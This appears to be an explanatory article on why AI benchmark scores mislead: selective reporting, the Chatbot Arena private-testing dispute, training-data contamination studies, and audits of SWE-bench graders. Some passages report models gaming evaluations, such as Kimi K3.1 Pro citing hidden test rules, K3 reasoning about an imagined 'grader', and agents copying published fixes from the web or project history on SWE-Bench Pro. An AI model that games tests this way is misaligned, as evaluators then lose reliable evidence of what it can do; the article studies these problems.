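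Some of the other explanations may also apply to language models. Models trained on similar web text probably share many mistakes, although the ImageNet figures don't show how many. Open-ended questions leave an attacker with many possible answers, as ImageNet's categories do, while a four-option question is closer to a two-way choice. Recht and colleagues left language tasks to future work. If test items have leaked into the training data, that may raise scores far more than repeated testing does.

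### The best of ten

Selective reporting can inflate a score even when the developer neither uses feedback from the test nor tries to attack it. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 500 items and announces only the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the announced score will average about 82.8%. The average excess rises to about 2.0 standard errors with 27 versions and about 2.5 with 100.

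Versions of one model are unlikely to make independent errors, which reduces the excess. If they agreed as often as the ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied, the best of ten scores would be about 1.0 standard error too high instead of 1.5. When the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score also tends to be a better model, so only part of its lead is luck.

Testing the chosen version again on new items removes the bias, provided the developer reports only the second score. Readers can also allow for the bias if they know how many versions the developer tried, but they seldom know this.

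### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed test set to leak. Anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on Arena and then published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it launched Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena,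 and they disclose this in the paper.

To see how much a developer could gain from private testing, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped. They did, and a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But this also supports the criticism, because a company that can keep the higher score from two equally good entries benefits from chance.

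The larger disagreement is about how much testing many variants raises the best one's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the lower figure for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

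To gain 100 points from ten variants, a company would need variants whose scores typically differed by far more than this. Most of the gain would then come from finding a version that voters really prefer. LMArena considers that a proper use of the site, and for the company it is. But it gives the company an advantage over a rival that submits one model, and the version that voters prefer may not be the best for other purposes. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special case of this. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference (Willison, 2025).

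Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena rightly points out that ArenaHard has 500 items and uses a model as its grader, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters, but it is still a clear example of training that targets a benchmark.

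LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In an earlier reply it had written, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that companies could still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

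According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since September 2025 put a "preliminary" label on models that their makers first tested anonymously. The label stays until enough people have voted after the model's public release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, meets one of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations in full.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
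|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the provider receives the results of unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more for new or leading models |
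| List every retired model | A public list |

The label warns readers but may not remove the bias. If the votes from private testing still count after release, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point excess only to about 7 points. Dropping the old votes would remove the excess. Arena has dropped older votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

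Arena also has more at stake commercially than it did as an academic project. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). If many of the buyers are companies that Arena ranks, a rule requiring those companies to publish every private score could cost Arena a lot of revenue.

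## How much does leaked test material raise scores?

Picking the luckiest of ten equally good models adds about three points to a score on 500 items, but training on the answers can add far more. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained very small language models on the test sets of HELM-lite, a public collection of ten benchmarks. One model had 69 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. After training on nine of the ten test sets, it beat the best scores on the official leaderboard, with 98.0% against 95.6% on GSM8K and 88.5% against 80.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On OpenBookQA, the one test set it hadn't seen, it scored 0%, while guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%.

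Hasan and colleagues aimed to create a worst case. Real leaks are usually partial and mixed with a lot of other text, and their effect depends on what leaked and how often it appeared in the training data.

### Four degrees of exposure

The bakery problem from earlier (seven boxes of twelve rolls, with five left over) could affect a model's training in several ways.

| Exposure | What is in the training data | What a higher score may reflect |
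|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The bakery problem and its answer, 89 | Memory of that item |
| Semantic duplicate | The same problem about a florist's roses | Memory of the solution, and sometimes skill at similar items |
| Benchmark-targeted training | Thousands of new word problems in GSM8K's style | Real skill at such problems, perhaps little beyond them |
| General practice | Varied school mathematics with worked answers | Wider ability, plus familiarity with the format |

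Only exact copies and semantic duplicates count as contamination. General practice is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call "training on the test task". It is the easiest of the three to defend, since people also learn mathematics by solving problems. But it can distort comparisons, because a model that has practised exam questions may beat an equally capable one that hasn't.

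A model can also look up an answer during the test, even if it never saw it in training. Cursor, a maker of coding software, warns that this can happen with bugs from public projects.

### How many copies does it take?

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how exact copies of a test set in the training text affect scores, by training dozens of small models from scratch. The test set came from MATH and has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens (words and pieces of words). Each model's training text contained 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

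Models trained on up to ten copies of the test material scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Those 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the training text for the largest model, which trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and about a fifth for the smallest.

The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with the text reworded but the same numbers and one with only the numbers changed. Accuracy on both fell to 0.04% or less, even for models with 316 copies of the test in their training text. So the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems. But the models trained without any copies couldn't solve the altered problems either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a larger model that can already do some mathematics and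 might learn more from 5,000 worked solutions.

A single copy did have a clear effect on a more sensitive measure, the loss, which is lower when a model finds the correct solution text more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + K · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For models with no copies, they estimated E at 3.594. Almost every model with at least one copy already had a lower loss than that. If the curve holds, no amount of extra training on clean text could match the effect of one copy on this measure. That is a long extrapolation from five small model sizes, and the same single copy hardly changed the models' scores.

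The reason is that a model has to reproduce a whole solution to get the mark. If it gets each token of a memorised solution right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 tokens about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. In practice, a model becomes surer of a memorised text as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss on token number t as

Lₜ ≈ e + A · t^(−β)

and the chance of completing T tokens is roughly exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)). If e is above zero, this chance shrinks exponentially with length. If e is close to zero and β is greater than 1, the sum levels off, so the model can recite even very long solutions. More copies move a model towards this second case.

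Randomness in a model's output also disrupted memorised answers. Developers can increase this randomness by raising a setting called temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

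Training on extra fresh text diluted the copies and weakened their effect. Further training on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies but raised it for those trained on more, apparently because they forgot some of the memorised solutions. A model can therefore do worse on a test after further training because it has forgotten leaked answers, rather than because it has become less able.

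The threshold of about 100 copies probably doesn't apply to leading models. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies in this study, but commercial models also train on far more text. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, the size Meta has used for some Llama 4 models, 100 copies of MATH would make up about 0.0005% of the text.

### The same problem in other words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) counted semantic duplicates by searching training data by meaning instead of matching text. They searched about 260 gigabytes of text from the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. This included 1% of the data from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and all the data from post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant.

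A program first found the training texts closest in meaning to each test item. Gemini 3 Flash then classified up to 100 of these texts from each of five datasets by whether learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test item. This criterion covers more than reworded test items, since it includes more general problems with the same solution.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, and for 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. They found none for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in one post-training dataset. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

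The researchers call their counts lower bounds because Gemini missed some duplicates and they checked only the closest matches. But false matches inflate the counts. Compared with the researchers' own labels, Gemini wrongly labelled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. With 100 checks per test item, even a 1% error rate would give about 63% of items at least one false match. A second model rechecked the pairs Gemini had labelled as duplicates, which should have removed many errors, but a safer figure for CodeForces is the 28.4% of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the close matches sampled were duplicates.

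Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The most effective one, which looks for a matching run of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, so many of the duplicates that are easy to catch were probably gone. The figures show that a great deal of leaked material gets through, though they don't measure what share of all leaked material a filter catches.

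### Seen and unseen halves

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 further on copies or duplicates of one half, the "seen" items, and then tested it on both halves. They also gave it a related benchmark as a control. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples.

| Benchmark (control) | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
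|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies of MBPP items raised scores a lot on the half the model had seen and barely at all on the other half, as one would expect from memorisation. On MuSR, the model improved by about 21 points on both halves, so it can't have been just recalling answers. It had learned something about how to solve MuSR puzzles, perhaps partly by imitating Claude's solutions.

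On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the seen half of the test set and 6.5 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one heavily altered version lowered scores. These results are hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the test set.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that a gain reaches new items from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing scores about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, which like MBPP asks for short Python programs, was the only control that was both closely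 related and not too hard for the model. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

The researchers also trained the model on the non-duplicate texts closest in meaning to the test items. This produced no substantial gain, and they conclude that similar topics alone don't explain the results. But their search found nothing resembling a MuSR puzzle, so for MuSR the comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from that of practice on new puzzles of the same type.

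### Gains at a realistic rate

Those experiments used high concentrations of leaked material. To test a more realistic level, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates of any given test item. They then trained two versions of each of three base models (models that have only been pretrained). The clean version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. For the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. The table shows the contaminated version's lead over the clean one after ten passes through the data.

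| Model | Lead on seen items (points) | Lead on unseen items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

A gain of 10 to 11 points on unseen items is large enough to reorder many leaderboards, and it means that deleting the leaked items from a test would not fully correct the score. The Olmo result is the least certain of the three. There was no difference on unseen items after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

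The amount of leaked material was realistic for each item but perhaps not for the benchmark as a whole. Because the training data included duplicates of all 125 items, MuSR puzzles made up one in 20 training examples. Such a high share might occur with simple Python exercises, which are common. It seems less likely for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data that the researchers searched. The experiment shows that a small amount of leaked material can raise scores, but the 10-point gain is not an estimate of how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

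### Letting a model continue the test

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of leaks in a model's behaviour. An early method was to supply the first half of a test question and see whether the model completed it word for word. A match suggests memorisation, but the model may have guessed the rest from the half it was given.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, as in an ordinary test, but made it keep writing after its answer. A base model tends to continue the pattern with more questions and answers. The researchers counted a test item as leaked if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

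Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's 164 problems along with their reference programs. In one case it answered the question and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set that contains GPQA Diamond. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, reproduced 9.1% and 6.7%.

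Long exact matches in the right order, typing errors included, are hard to explain unless the model trained on the test set. Matches on short or predictable items are weaker evidence. WinoGrande, for example, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model can often work out one from the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, but Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

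The method can't show that a model never saw the test items, since it may have seen items that it doesn't recite. It also can't show whether a developer included the test set on purpose or by accident. Four models are too few to establish the researchers' claim that leakage is getting worse.

### What were the leaked answers worth?

Qin and colleagues also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score for each benchmark by marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo fell from 80.0% to 75.0%, Hy3 from 79.9% to 78.6% and DeepSeek from 78.0% to 76.5%.

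This correction is harsh because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item without seeing it beforehand, when it might have answered many of them correctly anyway. Another approach is to exclude the leaked items and calculate the score on the rest. The last column below gives this score for ERNIE, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
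|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (only six items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

On this calculation, the leak added about nine points to ERNIE's GPQA score and five to its GSM8K score. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked GPQA questions right and 50% of the others, a difference far too large to be chance. Without the leaked questions, its GPQA score is about level with DeepSeek's and MiMo's, both 50.9% on the full set, so the leak may account for its whole lead on that benchmark. But leaving out leaked items on all 20 benchmarks lowers its average by only about one point, to roughly 84%, and ERNIE stays in first place.

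That figure is probably too high. Some of the remaining items may have leaked even though the model did not recite them, and the MuSR experiment suggests that training on leaked items can raise scores on the others. The leaked items may also differ in difficulty from the rest. ERNIE's score on completely new questions would be better evidence than either correction.

The Anti-Hack score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but more thorough grading and some different reference programs. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with the reference program, as the rule requires. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 3.7% on HumanEval. The correction even penalises the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's small loss.

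### Writing new questions

A new test avoids the need to identify leaked items. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of problems modelled on GSM8K, to look for models that scored lower on it than on the original.

The size of the new test limits what such a comparison can detect. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both an old test of 1,319 problems and a new one of 1,000, the standard error of the difference between its scores is about 1.7 points, so a drop of less than about 3.3 points could easily be chance. The new problems may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs apparently were. If every model drops by five points, harder problems are a likely explanation, but if one model drops by 15 and the others by five, that model probably had some advantage on the old test.

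Even a large drop in score on new test items doesn't show whether a model saw the original items or trained on imitations of them. A model may also show no drop despite a leak. Olmo 3 did equally well on both halves of MuSR after training on exact copies of one half, so a new set of MuSR puzzles might not have exposed the leak.

Good new questions take time to write. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, automated the writing with a system called ArxivRoll. Every six months, it turns passages from new research papers into questions that require models to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the correct continuation. The researchers keep the questions private until they have tested the models, then publish and retire them.

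The researchers measure overestimation from the relative gap between a model's public benchmark score P and its private score Q in the same field, 2(P − Q) / (P + Q). A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics benchmark and 50% on the private one has a gap of about 0.46. But the private task, putting the sentences of a mathematics paper in order, is very different from solving a mathematics problem. A model could have a large gap because it is better at solving problems, so a large gap is a reason to investigate the model, not an estimate of cheating. GSM1k's results are easier to interpret because its problems closely match GSM8K's in style.

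### Changing a familiar task

Small changes to an old task can show whether a model is relying on a remembered answer. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and updates the reference solutions and grading tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames.

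Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The altered tasks may be harder than the originals, because an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong even if it has never seen the original. The two drops, 13.3 and 15.8 points, are too close to tell apart with 89 tasks. Similar drops would be expected if the changes made the tasks harder for all models, but also if both models had trained for DeepSWE to a similar extent. Accidental leaks are less likely than with older coding benchmarks because, as Epoch AI explains, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects involved.

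If a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out also lost about 15 points, difficulty could explain the whole drop. Mistakes can also be evidence of recall. An agent that keeps the old filenames despite a new instruction may be recalling the original task, but an unrelated bug isn't evidence either way.

### Rules that nobody gave the model

In a November 2026 report for R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found errors of the first kind on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks with hidden grading tests. According to Qin and colleagues' account of the report, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

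Qin and colleagues found a similar difference. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule on 9 and K3 on 1. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions for 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated one on 34 and K3 on 6. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with further post-training. The difference therefore most likely came from that stage.

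A model might guess some hidden rules. In one task, which asked for a Bach-style four-part harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test used. Choirs have conventional ranges, so a well-informed model could come close without having seen the test. The automatic judge that decided what counted as a hidden rule may also have made mistakes. But guesses and judging errors should have affected K3 too, and the gap between the two models is large. The persistence of old rules after an edit is even harder to explain by guessing. Together these results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro had learned something specific to the hidden tests, although they don't show how, or how many points it gained. Coding benchmarks had leaked before. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported that material from that benchmark had reached models' training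 data.

K3's scores may not carry over to other work, despite its near-absence of hidden rules. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* compared its coding scores, which were close to those of the leading models, with its results on LatchBio's own biology tests, on most of which it performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. K3's written reasoning also repeatedly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and discussed at length what the test's authors might want. This could be a result of benchmark-targeted training. The gap in scores alone would be weak evidence, since a model can be better at coding than at biology for ordinary reasons, but the references to a grader suggest that K3 had learned to look for one.

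## Why did OpenAI reject two coding benchmarks in 2026?

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that advice. OpenAI rejected Verified partly because answers had leaked, but a more basic problem with both benchmarks was that their graders often failed correct solutions and sometimes passed wrong ones.

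### How a past bug becomes a test item

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and, according to its website, has 2,294 items from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. Their solution came with tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. To make an item, the benchmark's builders return the project to its state before the solution was added. The model gets the code and the issue text, but not the tests or the developers' solution, known as the reference fix.

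After the model edits the code, the grader runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the reference fix and passed after it, so it should show whether the model has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model must pass every test in both groups.

This method turns real work into test items with little effort, but the developers wrote their tests to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a setting has no effect. To pass, a model must add a warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a later discussion, which the model never sees.

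To remove such items, OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers had 93 software developers screen 1,699 items from the benchmark. Three developers reviewed each item, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of the items for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, the screening excluded 68.3%, and Verified's 500 items came from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI also warned at the time that models had probably trained on the projects involved.

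### The first audit

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

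The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that required details of the reference fix. One of these items comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of pylint, called pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. Python programmers can mark what type of value a function expects, and in the issue a user asks for the diagrams to show those types.

A model might make exactly that change and put the new code in a function called `read_type`. The grader then loads a test file that imports `get_annotation`, the function name used in the reference fix but never mentioned in the issue. The import fails, so none of the tests in the file run and the model gets no credit, even if its diagrams are correct.

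In another 18.8% of the audited items, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with one code change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 items, because the auditors had picked items that a model often failed. They were also less likely to find the opposite error, tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests make an item easier and it would seldom have been picked.

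To check for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each item for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some items, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code and its line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines and a comment word for word, but the reference fix deleted those lines. Any model that takes the test can read them in the project, so this example shows only that Opus had seen the old code. OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure had added to any model's score.

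### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if they were impossible to pass, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score in February was below that limit, but Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Even if Mythos 5 passed all 418 other items, it must also have passed about 60 of the flawed ones.

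Part of the explanation may be that the auditors were too pessimistic. They described the flawed items as extremely difficult or impossible, but a test that rejects many correct solutions can still accept others. They had also started from the failures of o3, a much weaker model than Mythos 5.

A model may also guess what a hidden test requires. The pylint test file imports `get_annotation` alongside `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style has some chance of choosing the right name. A thorough model might fix all three SymPy issues after reading about only one.

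Exposure is the other likely cause, and OpenAI found one example of it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but that would affect the score in the same way.

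Anthropic used a Claude model to check Mythos Preview's solutions for memorised code and distinctive comments, and concluded that contamination did not explain the improvement. A model that remembered only a function's name and wrote the rest afresh would probably pass this check. A better test would replace the hidden names with equally natural ones. Scores should then fall if the model had remembered the old names, and stay about the same if it was guessing well. Until someone runs such a test, scores well above 84% are best read as an unknown mix of better programming, good guesses and recall.

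Other testers still run Verified, with reservations. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and its results cover the 484 items that Epoch AI could validate on its own computers.

### The second audit

SWE-Bench Pro comes from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 items in four programming languages, and they generally require larger code changes than Verified's. OpenAI recommended Pro in February after finding less contamination in it than in Verified, but did not report an audit of its tests. Pro's items, like Verified's, came from past code changes and their tests, so the same kinds of grading error were likely.

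The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a check of the benchmark's items. An automated filter flagged 286 items based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each flagged item, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 items classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged item and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

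The two counts are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Both counts could also be too low, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged items.

The flaws were of four kinds: overly strict tests, requirements missing from the description, misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an item whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

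Tests that check too little make an item easier to pass, so subtracting all the broken items would put the ceiling too low. The engineers considered such tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 items. The other broken items, about 180, have flaws that should make them harder to pass. Subtracting only those puts the ceiling at about 75%, or about 77% using the agents' figures. The best score was above both, so a model must again have passed some items that should have been nearly impossible.

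### Wrong failures and wrong passes

A simple formula shows what grading errors do to a score. Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the items, the grader rejects a share r of correct solutions, and it accepts a share f of wrong ones. The expected score is

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

If a benchmark's tests wrongly fail 20% of correct solutions and wrongly pass 10% of incorrect ones, a model that truly solves 80% of the items scores 66%, and one that solves 70% scores 59%. The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from ten points to seven. The order can change only if the errors affect the models differently. Wrong failures do this when the tests require details that the task doesn't state, and one model knows or guesses them while another doesn't. Wrong passes favour a model that handles only the obvious case, because a more careful model gets no credit for its extra work.

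In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wrong passes by writing stricter tests for Verified. Their system first used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. It then produced plausible but faulty solutions that the existing tests accepted, and added tests to catch them. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%.

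| Agent | Original score | Score with stricter tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 to 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 to 6 |

All 30 agents changed rank, and one rose 11 places, but small changes in score were enough to reorder the top five, which had started within 2.4 points of each other. An earlier set of extra tests had rejected only 105 solutions and still changed the rank of 24 agents. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, so Verified still separated strong agents from weaker ones reasonably well, but it was much less reliable for choosing among the leaders.

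The stricter tests also had errors. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 items required details specific to the reference fix, the same fault that OpenAI had found in the original tests. They corrected these tests by hand. If they had left them out instead, the share of rejected solutions would have been about 15%, and scores would have fallen by an average of 11.2 points rather than 14.6.

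Some of the remaining rejections are also open to dispute. One item concerns how Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords. The new tests also use other types, such as whole numbers, and they rejected 25 solutions that would fail on such a password. Yu and colleagues consider these solutions wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention other types, so OpenAI's auditors might have objected to the new tests.

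Pro had the same weakness. Yu and colleagues report in their slides that the new tests rejected at least one previously accepted solution on 97 of 150 sampled Pro items. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average. Pro was harder than Verified, with the best agent scoring 33 points lower, but its tests were no better. The paper came out in March, a month after OpenAI had recommended Pro.

### Agents that find the published fix

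Public projects record every past change, and the fix for a SWE-bench item is usually on the web. Some versions of the tests also included later changes in the agent's copy of the project. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, adopted SWE-Bench Pro, it found agents taking fixes from both the web and their copies of the project. CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

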